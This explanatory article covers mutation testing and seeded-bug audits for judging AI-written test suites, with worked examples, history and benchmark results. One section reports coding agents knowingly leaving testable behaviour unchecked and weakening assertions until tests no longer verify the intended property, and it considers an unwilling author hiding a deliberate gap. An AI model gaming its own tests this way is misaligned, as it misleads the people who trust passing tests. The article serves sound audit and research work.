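# Mutation testing and seeded-bug audits of AI-written test suites

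## Mutants, seeded bugs and what they measure

Mutation testing is a method for judging software tests. An auditor makes many copies of a working program, puts one small fault into each and runs the tests on all of them. If the tests still pass on a faulty copy, they have missed that fault. Their score is the share of faulty copies they catch. A seeded-bug audit works the same way but uses fewer, more realistic bugs, which the auditor keeps secret from whoever writes the tests.

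Mutation testing and bug seeding are both more than fifty years old, but AI models now write tests in bulk, often for code they wrote themselves. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, point out that much of the trust people place in coding agents (AI models that read, edit and run code on their own) rests on passing tests, which the agents often wrote too. A test can pass because the program is right or because the test would pass on almost any program. One way to tell which is to break the program on purpose and see whether the test fails.

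### What a test checks and what coverage counts

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program with chosen inputs and reports pass or fail. The line that decides the outcome is the *assertion*, which compares what the program did with what it should have done. A *test suite* is a set of such tests that a machine can run automatically. Take a function that decides whether an employee of a shop may issue a refund:

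```python
def may_refund(amount, role, suspended):
    if suspended:
        return False
    return amount <= 500 or role == "manager"
```

A suspended employee may not refund anything. Anyone else may refund up to and including 500, and a manager may refund any amount. One test of this function could read:

```python
def test_clerk_at_the_limit():
    assert may_refund(500, "clerk", False) == True
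```

The function call is on the left of the comparison, and the expected value is on the right. Without the comparison, the test would still run the function but would fail only if the function crashed.

*Coverage* is the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) lists the common variants: line coverage counts source lines, statement coverage counts instructions, branch coverage counts the directions execution can take at an "if" or similar statement, and function coverage counts functions. For `may_refund`, two calls reach 100% on all four, one with a suspended employee and one with an employee in good standing.

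A coverage tool records which code ran but not what the test did with the result, so removing every assertion from a suite would leave its coverage unchanged. A slide in the Saarland University lecture *Mutation Testing* illustrates this with a test that runs the program for some time and then asserts that true is true. The test has full coverage and never fails. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, say coverage guarantees that a test executed a line, but not that it tested the line correctly. They still defend the metric because a low figure means that large parts of a product are completely untested. This seems right, since coverage is good at finding code that no test runs.

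Line coverage can also mislead when the average includes only test suites that run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that suites from DeepSeek models came close to 100% mean line coverage where they ran, but did not run at all for 75% to 93% of the classes under test.

### Two suites with the same coverage

Suite B consists of four calls to `may_refund`, each with the exact value that should come back.

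| Call | Amount | Role | Suspended | Suite B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | clerk | no | True |
| 2 | 501 | clerk | no | False |
| 3 | 900 | manager | no | True |
| 4 | 100 | clerk | yes | False |

Suite A makes the same four calls, but asserts only that the result is a boolean, meaning that it is either True or False:

```python
    assert isinstance(may_refund(500, "clerk", False), bool)
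```

Both suites pass. Both run every line and take both branches, so a coverage report cannot tell them apart.

A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one injected fault, and a *mutation operator* is a fixed rule for making mutants, such as replacing "or" with "and". The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) lists sample operators for C. Five of them, adapted to Python, produce the seven mutants below. The *reference version* is the program the auditor takes to be correct, which here is the function printed above. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the reference version and fails on the mutant. A mutant *survives* if no test in the suite kills it. The *mutation score* is the fraction of mutants that the suite kills.

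| Mutant | Change | Operator | Calls in suite B that kill it | Calls in suite A that kill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `<=` becomes `<` | relational operator replacement | 1 | none |
| 2 | `500` becomes `501` | constant replacement | 2 | none |
| 3 | `or` becomes `and` | logical connector replacement | 1, 3 | none |
| 4 | `==` becomes `!=` | relational operator replacement | 2, 3 | none |
| 5 | `if suspended` becomes `if not suspended` | unary operator insertion | 1, 3, 4 | none |
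| 6 | `return False` becomes `return True` | constant replacement | 4 | none |
| 7 | the suspended check disappears | statement deletion | 4 | none |

Suite B scores 7 out of 7 and suite A scores 0 out of 7.

The mutation score is meaningful only if the tests pass on the reference version, because a test that fails on every program would otherwise kill every mutant. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), a benchmark of AI-written suites, therefore discards tests that fail on the reference version before counting kills. It also runs each suite three times and drops tests whose result changes between runs. The tests that remain, which pass consistently on the reference version, are the *valid tests*.

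*Mutation 2000*, a review of the field by Offutt and Untch, gives three conditions that a test case must meet to kill a mutant. It must reach the changed code, the changed code must put the program into a different state, and the difference must reach the output. Call 4 never reaches the changed line in mutant 1 because the function has already returned. Calls 2 and 3 reach it, but 501 and 900 fail both versions of the comparison, so the state doesn't differ. Only call 1 kills this mutant, because only an amount of exactly 500 gives different results for "at most 500" and "less than 500". Mutant 5 fails the third condition under call 2. It takes the wrong branch and returns False from the wrong line, but False is also the correct answer.

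Suite A meets these three conditions whenever suite B does. Under mutant 6, suite A's fourth test checks a suspended clerk and receives the wrong value, True, but it passes because it only asserts that the result is a boolean. So a suite with its own assertions must meet a fourth condition, which is that the assertion rejects the wrong value. *Assertion strength* is how much wrong behaviour a test's assertions would reject once the test has executed the code, and the two suites differ only in this.

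Early mutation tools would have given suites A and B the same score. In the process that Offutt and Untch describe, a test case is just an input. A person confirms that the original program handles it correctly, and the tool then compares the mutant's output with the original's. Both suites contain the same four inputs, so each would get 7 out of 7. An audit of an AI-written suite has to run the tests as written and count only the bugs that make a test fail. Otherwise it measures only the choice of inputs and gives the suite credit for checks it doesn't contain.

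### What the score leaves open

A perfect score applies only to the mutants on the list. Suite B could lose call 3 and still kill all seven, since other calls also kill mutants 3, 4 and 5. But only call 3 checks that a manager may go above 500, so a mutant that replaces the manager comparison with False would survive the shortened suite. The textbook's list includes an operator that replaces a condition with a constant in this way. The full suite B kills that mutant, but someone could add a different eighth mutant that it misses.

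The score also depends on the reference version being correct. *Fault-Based Testing* uses the example of a small program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh files, which one author used regularly and believed to be correct. A test file that mixed DOS and Unix line endings should have killed a certain mutant but did not, because the original program had a bug that made it fail on that file in the same way as the mutant. *Fault-Based Testing* notes that a simple check against the expected output would have revealed the bug.

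A related limit is that mutants are made from existing code. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) treats coverage and mutation score as complementary, since coverage shows whether tests run the code and mutation score shows whether they check it with meaningful assertions. But it observes that both measure the code as written and not whether the code does what its documentation promises. Suppose the shop also had a rule that refunds expire after thirty days, and the programmer forgot it. No small change to the four lines of `may_refund` would represent the missing rule, so suite B would keep its perfect score.

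Within these limits, the gap between how often AI-written tests pass and how often they catch bugs is large enough to be worth measuring. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written requirement from a real project, hid the code that implements it, and asked for a test. They then ran the agent's test and the developers' test against the same mutants. They call an agent's test kill-complete if it passes on the real code and kills every mutant that the developers' test kills. The configuration whose tests passed most often, the Codex command-line agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements and a kill-complete test for 33.8%.

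That standard is strict, since the developers' test kills about 120 mutants per requirement on average and missing a single one counts as failure. Lowering the threshold to 95% of the developers' kills raised the success rate, but only to 53.9% at most. Qi and colleagues also note that an empty test could pass in their setting, because the framework accepts steps with empty bodies.

### Where the two methods came from

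Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a 1971 term paper titled "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs". *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which later papers cite as the origin, presented the idea to working programmers as a way to save effort. It argued that tests that uncover simple errors are often also effective against much more complex ones, so a tester can aim at the simple ones. Lipton also supervised an early doctoral thesis on the subject, Budd's *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data* (1980), which credits him in its acknowledgments with originating the concept.

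Tools for Fortran followed, and then, in 1987, a toolset called Mothra with 22 mutation operators. Industry mostly ignored them. Offutt and Untch blame weak economic incentives for strict testing, the difficulty of fitting the method into ordinary development, and a lack of automation. The method takes a lot of computation because the number of mutants grows with the number of data references multiplied by the number of data objects in the code, and each mutant needs at least one test run. People then had to examine the surviving mutants by hand.

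Seeded bugs have a separate origin. Gerald Weinberg suggested them in his 1971 book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, under the name "bebugging". He took the idea from radar surveillance in SAGE, the American air-defence system of the time. An operator might spend eight hours watching a screen for something very rare, such as an unidentified aircraft, and their attention would drift. SAGE therefore put artificial events on the screen at a steady rate, which kept operators alert. The system could distinguish these events from real ones, so it could also estimate how well each operator was performing.

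Weinberg proposed a system that would insert random errors into a program, record where they were, and hide the record from the programmer who had to find them. He wanted to motivate programmers at least as much as to measure them, since a programmer who knows that someone else has planted errors in the program has less room for overconfidence. The rate at which a programmer finds the planted errors also gives an estimate of the rate at which they remove the unknown ones. Using seeded bugs to estimate how many real faults remain in a program was a separate step, which goes back to Harlan Mills. Weinberg conceded at the outset that artificial bugs do not imitate real ones as well as an artificial aircraft on a radar screen imitates a real one.

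In current usage, a *seeded bug*, or canary bug, is a realistic bug that someone plants in secret to see whether the tests catch it. A tool makes mutants by the thousand from fixed rules, each in its own copy of the program. Someone has to design each seeded bug to look like an ordinary mistake, which limits how many an auditor can plant. A seeded bug also becomes much less useful once the test author learns where it is.

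### The two assumptions behind mutation testing

A mutation score matters only if test suites that catch small artificial faults, such as 500 changed to 501, also catch the faults that programmers really make. That inference depends on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write code that is correct or very nearly so. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.

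Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out how the two fit together. Let f be the intended behaviour, P the program, D the set of test inputs and Φ the set of programs "close" to P. The competent programmer hypothesis says that either P computes f, or some program Q in Φ does. Now suppose that D satisfies two conditions:

1. P gives the right output on every input in D.
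2. Every Q in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different output from P on at least one input in D.

Then P is correct. If it were not, then by the hypothesis some Q in Φ would be correct, and Q would behave differently from P. By condition 2, their outputs would differ on some input in D. P would then be wrong on that input, which contradicts condition 1.

The argument is valid, but Φ contains every program that a competent programmer might have written by mistake, which is far too many to run. The coupling effect permits a much smaller set μ, the mutants, which are programs "very close" to P. Budd and colleagues put the effect as a question: if D separates P from everything in μ, does it also separate P from everything in Φ?

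Researchers who helped found the field proved that the coupling effect holds for some restricted kinds of program. One is the decision table, which lists combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions that follow from each. A table with n conditions has up to 2ⁿ possible inputs, but it has at most two mutants per entry, and each mutant needs at most one test. The proof requires, among other things, that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. Without that requirement, the researchers found two tables that behave differently but agree on a set of inputs that eliminates every mutant of the first. The coupling effect is therefore not a theorem about programs in general.

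*Fault-Based Testing* gives an informal reason to expect it anyway. A complex change to a program is made up of several small changes, and a test that catches one of them will tend to catch the complex change too, unless the other small changes mask that one's effect.

Mutants 1 and 2 of `may_refund` illustrate masking. Suite B kills each of them separately. With both changes in one copy, the condition becomes `amount < 501`. If amounts are always whole numbers, the changes cancel and the copy behaves like the reference version. Testers call such a copy an *equivalent mutant*. No test can kill it, so Offutt and Untch leave equivalent mutants out of the score's denominator. If amounts can include cents, the copy wrongly lets a clerk refund 500.50, but all four calls in suite B still return the expected results, so the suite misses the combined fault. The pair is contrived, but the coupling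 effect allows for such exceptions, because it claims only that tests that catch simple faults also catch most combinations of them.

The evidence for the two assumptions is uneven. Offutt and Untch date the first empirical support for the coupling effect to 1992 and theoretical support to 1995. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) reports that several extensive studies agree that the effect exists, but calls the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis inconclusive. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of mutation testing at Google, argues that mutants' coupling to real software faults should be checked, because only coupled mutants are worth killing.

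The assumption about competence is the less secure of the two, and it also seems to be the worse fit for AI-written code. *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) describes the view of error behind mutation testing, in which the programmer has a sound mental model and slips while transcribing it into code. That covers typing 501 for 500, but not misreading the refund policy. A person or a model that misreads the policy can write code that is wrong in several places at once, even though every line does what its author meant. In such cases mutation testing has to rely entirely on the coupling effect.

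The position in *Fault-Based Testing* seems sensible. Mutation testing can guarantee something only if both assumptions hold, but other ways of judging tests offer no guarantees either, and mutation testing can be useful even to someone who doesn't accept the assumptions. Any conclusion about software quality is then only as good as the *fault model*, the auditor's idea of which faults might occur.

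### A limited author and an unwilling one

Mutants may survive a test suite because its author couldn't write a better one, or because the author could have but didn't.

*TestSuiteBench* shows the first kind well. Egashira and colleagues gave agents a detailed specification for each of 165 applications and asked for a complete test suite. For the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, 96.1% of the tests were valid, and the suites killed 55.5% of the mutants. When the same agents wrote programs from these specifications, the best passed about 93% of the reference tests, so misunderstanding the specifications cannot be the main problem. Many of the misses look like ordinary oversights. For example, one specification requires a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignores the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite tests the command with only one path, so the mutant survives.

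Even here "unable" is a little too strong. Sol's mutation score rose from 31.3% to 46.5% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to extra high. Some failures that look like a lack of ability are therefore due to low reasoning effort, which a user may well have chosen to stay within a budget.

A *deliberate gap* is a behaviour that an unwilling author knows matters and could test, but leaves unchecked. Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs in which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests, including the model's reasoning. In 15.3% of the runs, the agent left relevant source code unread or knowingly omitted something it could have tested. In 11.1%, they found a lasting fault in the tests' criteria for correctness. Some of these suites preserved behaviour the agent had recognised as wrong. In others, the agent had weakened assertions until they no longer established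 the intended property, which is roughly how a suite B turns into a suite A.

The records show that a model can know about a gap in its own test suite even when nothing in the tests reveals it. None of this amounts to sabotage, though. The first figure doesn't separate what the model didn't know from what it chose to do, and an agent that drops an objective may just be trying to finish.

A surviving mutant looks the same whether the suite's author was limited or unwilling, but the auditor can infer different things from it. A limited author tends to miss things where the work is long or difficult, so a reasonable sample of faults gives some idea of how much else the suite misses. An unwilling author needs only one gap, and can put it where the usual mutation operators seldom make a change that matters. The resulting suite could kill nearly every mutant and still miss the one bug that somebody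 wanted to get through. Since the auditor usually does not know which kind of author wrote the suite, they need to spread enough faults across the code to measure the suite's general strength, and aim some at the behaviours where one unchecked case would do serious damage.

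## Choosing which faults to inject

The seven mutants of `may_refund` came from a textbook list of operators. Auditors now draw their faults from fixed rules like these, from language models that read the code, from models that also read the tests, from agents that work on a whole project, and from systems built around one kind of harm. The faults become more like those that occur in practice roughly in that order, and each one takes more work to make and check.

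### Fixed operators

The easiest mutants to make come from a tool that takes the program and its tests and applies fixed operators to the code wherever they fit. PIT does this for Java by changing the compiled bytecode, and it has 29 operators. mutmut and Cosmic Ray work on Python, and Stryker works on JavaScript. With the same code and settings, such a tool makes the same mutants every time, so an auditor can compare two suites on the same faults.

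Many of these mutants give the auditor little information. Mutant 5 of `may_refund`, which reverses the check for suspended employees, breaks the function so badly that three of suite B's four calls kill it. Mutants 5 and 6 are also redundant once mutant 7 is on the list. Mutant 7 drops the suspended check, so a test kills it only if a suspended employee asks for a refund that would otherwise be allowed, and any such test also kills mutants 5 and 6. A suite containing only that test would score 3 out of 7 for checking a single rule.

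*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how wasteful rule-based mutation can be. The researchers ran mutmut on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and got 2,841 mutants. Of these, 1,063 crashed or timed out and the tests killed another 1,473, leaving 305 survivors. To find out which survivors were real faults, the researchers ran EvalPlus, an extended suite with about 80 times as many tests. It killed 126 of them, so only 4.4% of all the mutants exposed a gap that the larger suite could confirm. The other 179 survivors might have been equivalent mutants or faults that EvalPlus also missed.

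A second weakness is that mutation operators change syntax without regard to meaning. An operator can turn `<=` into `<`, but it can't replace a count of rows with a count of columns, because nothing in the language's grammar connects the two names.

The choice of faults matters particularly for AI-written code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) classifies the errors in AI-written patches that were wrong but passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. In 46% the logic was wrong, and 29% were incomplete fixes that repaired the main case but missed related branches or calls elsewhere. Type confusions made up 13%, and boundary errors, such as being off by one or mishandling empty input, made up 12%. The relational and constant operators best imitate boundary errors, the smallest group. The sample is skewed, since the existing tests may already have caught most of the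 boundary errors, but the skew is useful to an auditor, who is mainly interested in faults that get past tests.

### Mutants written by a language model

A language model can write mutants if an auditor gives it some source code and asks for bugs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared three ways of asking:

- LLMorpheus hides a piece of code, such as the condition of an "if", behind a placeholder and asks the model for three ways to fill it.
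- BugFarm uses a small model to choose lines and a large one to rewrite them.
- LLMut, the researchers' own prompt, supplies the surrounding method and six examples of real bugs, and asks for one mutant per line of code.

They tried these with various models, and also ran two rule-based tools, PIT and Major, and two older tools based on small trained models. Together, the fifteen set-ups produced more than 700,000 mutants.

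The test bed was 851 real Java bugs. Each came with a corrected version and at least one test that fails on the bug. The researchers mutated the corrected version and checked whether the mutants failed the same tests as the real bug, using three measures of closeness:

- The *real-bug detection rate* is the share of real bugs for which the tests that reveal the bug also kill at least one mutant.
- The *coupling rate* is the share of mutants that at least one bug-revealing test kills.
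- The *Ochiai coefficient* compares the set of tests that fail on a mutant, F_m, with the set that fail on the real bug, F_b. It equals |F_m ∩ F_b| / √(|F_m| × |F_b|).

The Ochiai coefficient is 1 if a bug and a mutant make exactly the same tests fail, and 0 if they have no failing test in common. If the bug makes two tests fail, and the mutant makes one of those and one other fail, the coefficient is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5.

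| Set-up | Real bugs detected | Coupling rate | Mean Ochiai | Mutants that compile | Duplicates | Mutation score of the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.541 |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 35.5% | 97% | 0.0% | 0.521 |
| BugFarm, GPT-4o | 58.6% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 74.1% | 7.5% | 0.762 |
| LLMorpheus, GPT-4o | 68.5% | 51.7% | 24.1% | 67.8% | 7.1% | 0.754 |
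| LLMut, GPT-4o | 89.9% | 50.6% | 56.2% | 76.4% | 7.8% | 0.737 |
| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 59.8% | 77.6% | 7.5% | 0.749 |
| LLMut, StarChat | 38.5% | 34.0% | 21.7% | 16.4% | 12.8% | 0.507 |

Wang and colleagues found average real-bug detection rates of 76.47% for the language-model approaches and 44.15% for the rule-based ones, but results varied widely within each group. Major, a rule-based tool, did better than BugFarm, which uses a language model. PIT, also rule-based, did better than LLMut when LLMut ran on StarChat, a small, older model. PIT made about sixteen times as many mutants as Major but matched fewer real bugs. The auditor's choice of tool, prompt and model seems to matter about as much as whether they use a language model.

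The language models did well when they made changes that mutation operators cannot. Two of the LLMut set-ups introduced 49 new types of syntax element into the code, compared with 2 for Major. In one mutant, GPT-3.5 predicted from the variable name `rightBlock` that there would be a `leftBlock` and swapped the two, a mistake that a tired programmer might well make.

However, about a quarter of the mutants from the better models do not compile. In a sample of 384 such failures from GPT-3.5, the most common cause was a call to a method that does not exist. Language models also produce duplicates, and GPT-4o took more than fifty times as long as PIT to make each mutant. Most of this waste does little harm to the audit, because a compiler rejects the broken mutants and a text comparison removes the duplicates. Equivalent mutants are harder to remove, but GPT-4o produced only slightly more of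 them than Major (3.1% versus 2.0%).

The models may have memorised the bugs, since 605 of the 851 come from Defects4J, a well-known public collection whose bugs date from 2006 to 2019. The researchers therefore added 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after most of the models' training cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3, which had the best detection rate, was released later and could have seen the contest bugs. But GPT-4o-Mini, whose training data ended in 2023, detected 90.8% of the bugs overall, so DeepSeek's later release probably made little difference.

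Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, built a system called SMART to fix some of these weaknesses. It works in four steps:

1. It splits a method into chunks along its control flow, so that a loop or an "if" stays in one piece.
2. For each chunk, it retrieves the most similar cases from 130,000 real bugs and their fixes.
3. It shows a model the whole method, the chunk and the retrieved bugs, and asks for single-line mutants of that chunk only.
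4. The model has had extra training on 13,760 mutants that bug-revealing tests are known to kill.

In one example, the system retrieved a real bug that confused rows with columns. The model then replaced a call that returned the number of rows in a chart's data with one that returned the number of columns.

On 1,991 Java bugs, SMART did better than LLMut on every average below. "Delivered" is the share of the requested mutants that came back in a readable form.

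| Measure | LLMut | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 42.89% | 65.6% |
| Not duplicates | 87.38% | 95.62% |
| Compile | 88.85% | 90.21% |
| Real bugs detected | 57.86% | 92.61% |
| Coupling rate | 53.12% | 54.94% |
| Mean Ochiai | 25.61% | 38.44% |

A SMART mutant is hardly more likely than an LLMut mutant to fail a bug-revealing test (the coupling rate), so the improvement in detection must come mostly from reaching more of the bugs. Part of this comes from returning mutants for more bugs, since a bug with no mutants cannot count as detected. That doesn't explain all of it, because with Qwen-2.5-32B on the contest bugs, SMART made fewer mutants than LLMut (20,828 against 25,265) and still raised detection from 80.62% to 94.50%. Wang and colleagues found that splitting the code into chunks helped more than retrieval or extra training. One plausible reason is that chunking stops a model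 from putting all its mutants in the same few lines.

Detection rates from these two studies are not directly comparable. LLMut with GPT-4o detected 89.9% of the real bugs in the earlier comparison, but only 29.91% of the Defects4J bugs and 7.36% of the contest bugs in the SMART experiments. The bug sets differ, and in the SMART experiments GPT-4o returned only a small fraction of the requested mutants. SMART also uses 4.6 queries per method, compared with one for LLMut, and its extra training took between about 4 and 21 hours, depending on the model.

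SMART restricts each mutant to one line. So does *Test vs Mutant* (2026), in which one agent writes mutants while another writes tests. *Test vs Mutant* gives two reasons for the restriction. Single-line changes compile more often, and the coupling effect implies that tests that catch simple faults should also catch complex ones. The restriction is sensible, but a one-line mutant cannot reproduce an incomplete fix that misses three call sites.

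### Mutants written with the tests in view

A model that sees only the source code will often write a bug that the tests already catch, so Kiele and colleagues also showed the model the tests. Their prompt contains the problem statement, the correct solution and the benchmark's own tests, which they call base tests. They ask the model to find valid inputs that the tests don't cover, plan a small change that affects the output only for those inputs, and trace the changed code by hand against each base test. They also forbid arbitrary "magic numbers", which rules out bugs triggered by only one odd value.

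Suite B without call 3 has a gap of this kind. A model given the remaining calls could remove the manager's exception because no manager appears in them. Nothing in `may_refund` alone would favor that change over any other.

The researchers used each of five models to make one mutant per problem, then ran the base tests and the EvalPlus tests. A mutant counted as a confirmed fault if it passed every base test and failed at least one EvalPlus test. Besides HumanEval, they used MBPP, a set of 378 problems with three base tests each. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model.

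| Source of mutants | Confirmed faults, HumanEval | Confirmed faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests in view | 144 of 164 (87.8%) | 299 of 378 (79.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 87 of 378 (23.0%) |
| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4.4%) | 195 of 3,427 (5.7%) |

All five models did better when shown the tests, but the weakest, GPT-4.1 Mini, reached only 31.7% on HumanEval. Telling a model to evade the tests may matter as much as showing it the tests. In the earlier LLMut experiments, a prompt that included the test code did slightly worse than one without it, and Kiele and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt didn't tell the model to evade the tests.

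The confirmed faults were not noticeably subtler than the others, but they fell in different places. In most set-ups, the median fault caused between 10% and 30% of the extended tests to fail, whether or not the model had seen the base tests.

Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants passed even the extended tests. One of the researchers read them all and judged 49 to be real faults, 9 to be equivalent and 7 to depend on an ambiguity in the task. If those labels are right, the success rates are slightly too low. But nobody checked the labels independently, and some are debatable. For example, one of the 49 concerns how often an empty string occurs in another string, which few users will ever need to know.

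When the researchers let Gemini try up to three times on HumanEval and told it which test had caught the previous attempt, its success rate without the tests in the prompt rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. Each failure message reveals part of a test, which makes the increase less surprising. With the tests in the prompt from the start, the rate rose to 98.2%.

GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took roughly 7 to 12 times as long as mutmut to produce one candidate. But it was faster per confirmed fault on HumanEval, taking 36.6 seconds compared with 54.0 for mutmut.

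These were small, self-contained functions with few tests, and the study did not vary the strength of the base tests. In a real project with a large test suite, a model has far more to read and fewer gaps to exploit. An auditor will also seldom have an extended suite to confirm that the surviving faults are real, so a person has to judge each one, usually by writing the missing test.

### Mutants built by agents

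A coding agent can spread a bug over several files of a project and revise it if the first attempt fails. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used agents in this way to build a benchmark for AI-written test suites. The benchmark contains 2,636 faulty variants of the solutions to 800 software tasks, including a subset that spans nine programming languages. The variants are meant to pass a test suite despite their faults.

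Sun and colleagues evaluated seven models as test authors. The average detection rate was 71.04% with conventionally made mutants and 39.81% with the agents' mutants. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a detection rate of 36.15% and a verification rate of 10.20%. These two rates differ by a factor of three and a half, so readers should be wary of comparing either with a mutation score from elsewhere without first matching the denominators.

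The fall in detection shows that the agents' mutants are harder to catch. The researchers credit this to greater realism, but a mutant can also survive because it is obscure or equivalent. In the Java comparison, LLMut's mutants with GPT-4o resembled real bugs more closely than Major's did, yet the developers' tests killed a larger share of them (0.737 against 0.521). Realism has to be measured separately from difficulty, by comparing the mutants with real bugs.

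Another approach starts from the requirements, as *TestSuiteBench* does when it builds each mutant to break a single one. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents carry out long written proposals for large software systems, sets out the steps:

1. Change one section of the proposal that a programmer could implement.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the correct solution so that it follows the changed text.
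3. Require each candidate to name the section and requirement it violates, describe the correct and the faulty behaviour, and give a concrete scenario in which they differ.
4. Have language-model judges and human experts review what remains.

An accepted mutant must also pass the tests of behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

If a shop's program has a rule that refunds expire thirty days after purchase, an auditor can change it to thirty days after delivery. This is a believable misreading of the requirement, and the change might affect the order records, the refund page and the nightly reports. No fixed mutation operator would produce it. If the tests miss the fault, the auditor has a plain statement of the untested requirement. Creating faults this way takes written requirements and expert time, so it suits a few dozen important rules better than a whole codebase.

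### Mutants aimed at one feared harm

Sometimes an auditor cares about one kind of failure far more than the rest. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system called ACH, which Meta used to protect its apps against privacy faults. It makes relatively few mutants and concentrates them on the concern:

1. An engineer describes the concern in ordinary language.
2. A language model reads a class (a unit of code) and its existing tests, and writes a version with a fault of that kind.
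3. The system discards versions that do not build or that the existing tests already catch.
4. A language model judges whether each remaining mutant is equivalent to the original.
5. A language model writes a test for the mutant, and the system keeps the test only if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.
6. Engineers decide whether to accept the test.

Meta applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes on seven platforms, producing 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. Describing a harm in the prompt evidently does not guarantee that the resulting faults would cause it. An auditor who reports a score for "privacy faults" should first have someone check that the faults would harm privacy.

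The equivalence detector was right about 79% of the mutants it called equivalent (precision) and found 47% of all equivalent mutants (recall). Simple preprocessing raised precision to 95% and recall to 96%. Step 5 is a useful check on the detector, because a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant proves that the two behave differently.

The refund function shows why aiming is worthwhile. Say the shop's main fear is that someone under suspension gets money out. A mutant aimed at that fear could exempt managers from the suspension check:

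```python
    if suspended and role != "manager":
        return False
```

This mutant lets a suspended manager refund any amount. Suite B kills all seven original mutants but misses this one because the only suspended employee in its tests is a clerk. Targeted mutants like this matter most if a test author might have left such a gap on purpose.

### The same tests with different scores

In the HumanEval experiment, one set of tests can be scored on three sets of mutants. The table shows how many mutants the base tests killed, excluding mutants that crashed or timed out.

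| Mutants of the 164 HumanEval solutions | Ran | Killed by the base tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 164 | 143 | 87% |
| mutmut | 1,778 | 1,473 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests in view | 157 | 4 | 3% |

The tests and the functions are the same in every row. The 3% is low because the model was trying to get past these particular tests, so it is almost no evidence of their general strength. In the Java comparison, nothing was trying to get past the developers' tests, but their scores still ranged from 0.507 to 0.787 across the fifteen set-ups.

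A mutation score means little without a description of the injected faults. The description should name the tool and its operators, or the model and its prompt. It should also state which code the auditor mutated, how many mutants the auditor discarded and why, and whether the mutants' author could see the tests. Language models do not reliably give the same output twice, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so the auditor should save the mutants themselves.

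Two test suites should be compared on mutants whose author saw neither suite. If a model writes mutants to evade suite A and the auditor then runs suites A and B on them, A will look worse than it is. The mutants should probably also come from a different model than the one that wrote the tests, since a model that overlooked a case when writing tests may overlook it again when writing mutants.

| Audit question | Suitable source of faults | Main caution |
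|---|---|---|
| Has the suite improved since the last version? | Fixed operators, with the same tool and settings | Trivial and redundant mutants inflate both scores |
| Would the suite catch ordinary programming mistakes? | A language model that sees only the code | Results vary widely with the model and prompt |
| Which behaviours does this suite leave unchecked? | A language model that sees the code and the tests | The survivors are a list of gaps and give no fair score |
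| Would the suite catch a misread requirement or a fault across several files? | Agents, or mutants built from written requirements | Experts must review the mutants, and hard to catch does not mean realistic |
| Would the suite catch a bug that causes one particular harm? | Mutants aimed at that harm | Someone must confirm that each mutant could cause it |

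## Running the suite and computing the score

Once the auditor has a test suite and a list of mutants, most of the audit consists of running the suite against each mutant and counting how many the suite detects. The reliability of that count depends above all on which tests the auditor trusts and which mutants the auditor leaves out.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the suite. Save the tests, the reference version, the mutants and the software environment, so that nobody can adjust the tests after seeing which mutants survive.
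2. Run the suite several times on the reference version.
3. Remove every test that failed in any of these runs, and keep a list of the removed tests. The rest are the valid tests.
4. Discard mutants that don't compile and mutants that duplicate others, as Wang and colleagues did before scoring. Run the valid tests on each remaining mutant, with a time limit in case the change makes a loop run forever.
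5. For each kill, record which test failed and how: whether an assertion failed, the program crashed or the time ran out.
6. Sort the survivors into mutants in code that no test runs, mutants that some test runs without failing, and equivalent mutants.

Without steps 2 and 3, a test that fails on everything would earn a perfect score. These steps also catch more ordinary mistakes. Suppose a test author misreads the refund limit and writes a test that expects a clerk to be allowed to refund 501. The test fails on the reference version and also on five of the seven mutants, so an auditor who skipped these steps would credit the test with five kills.

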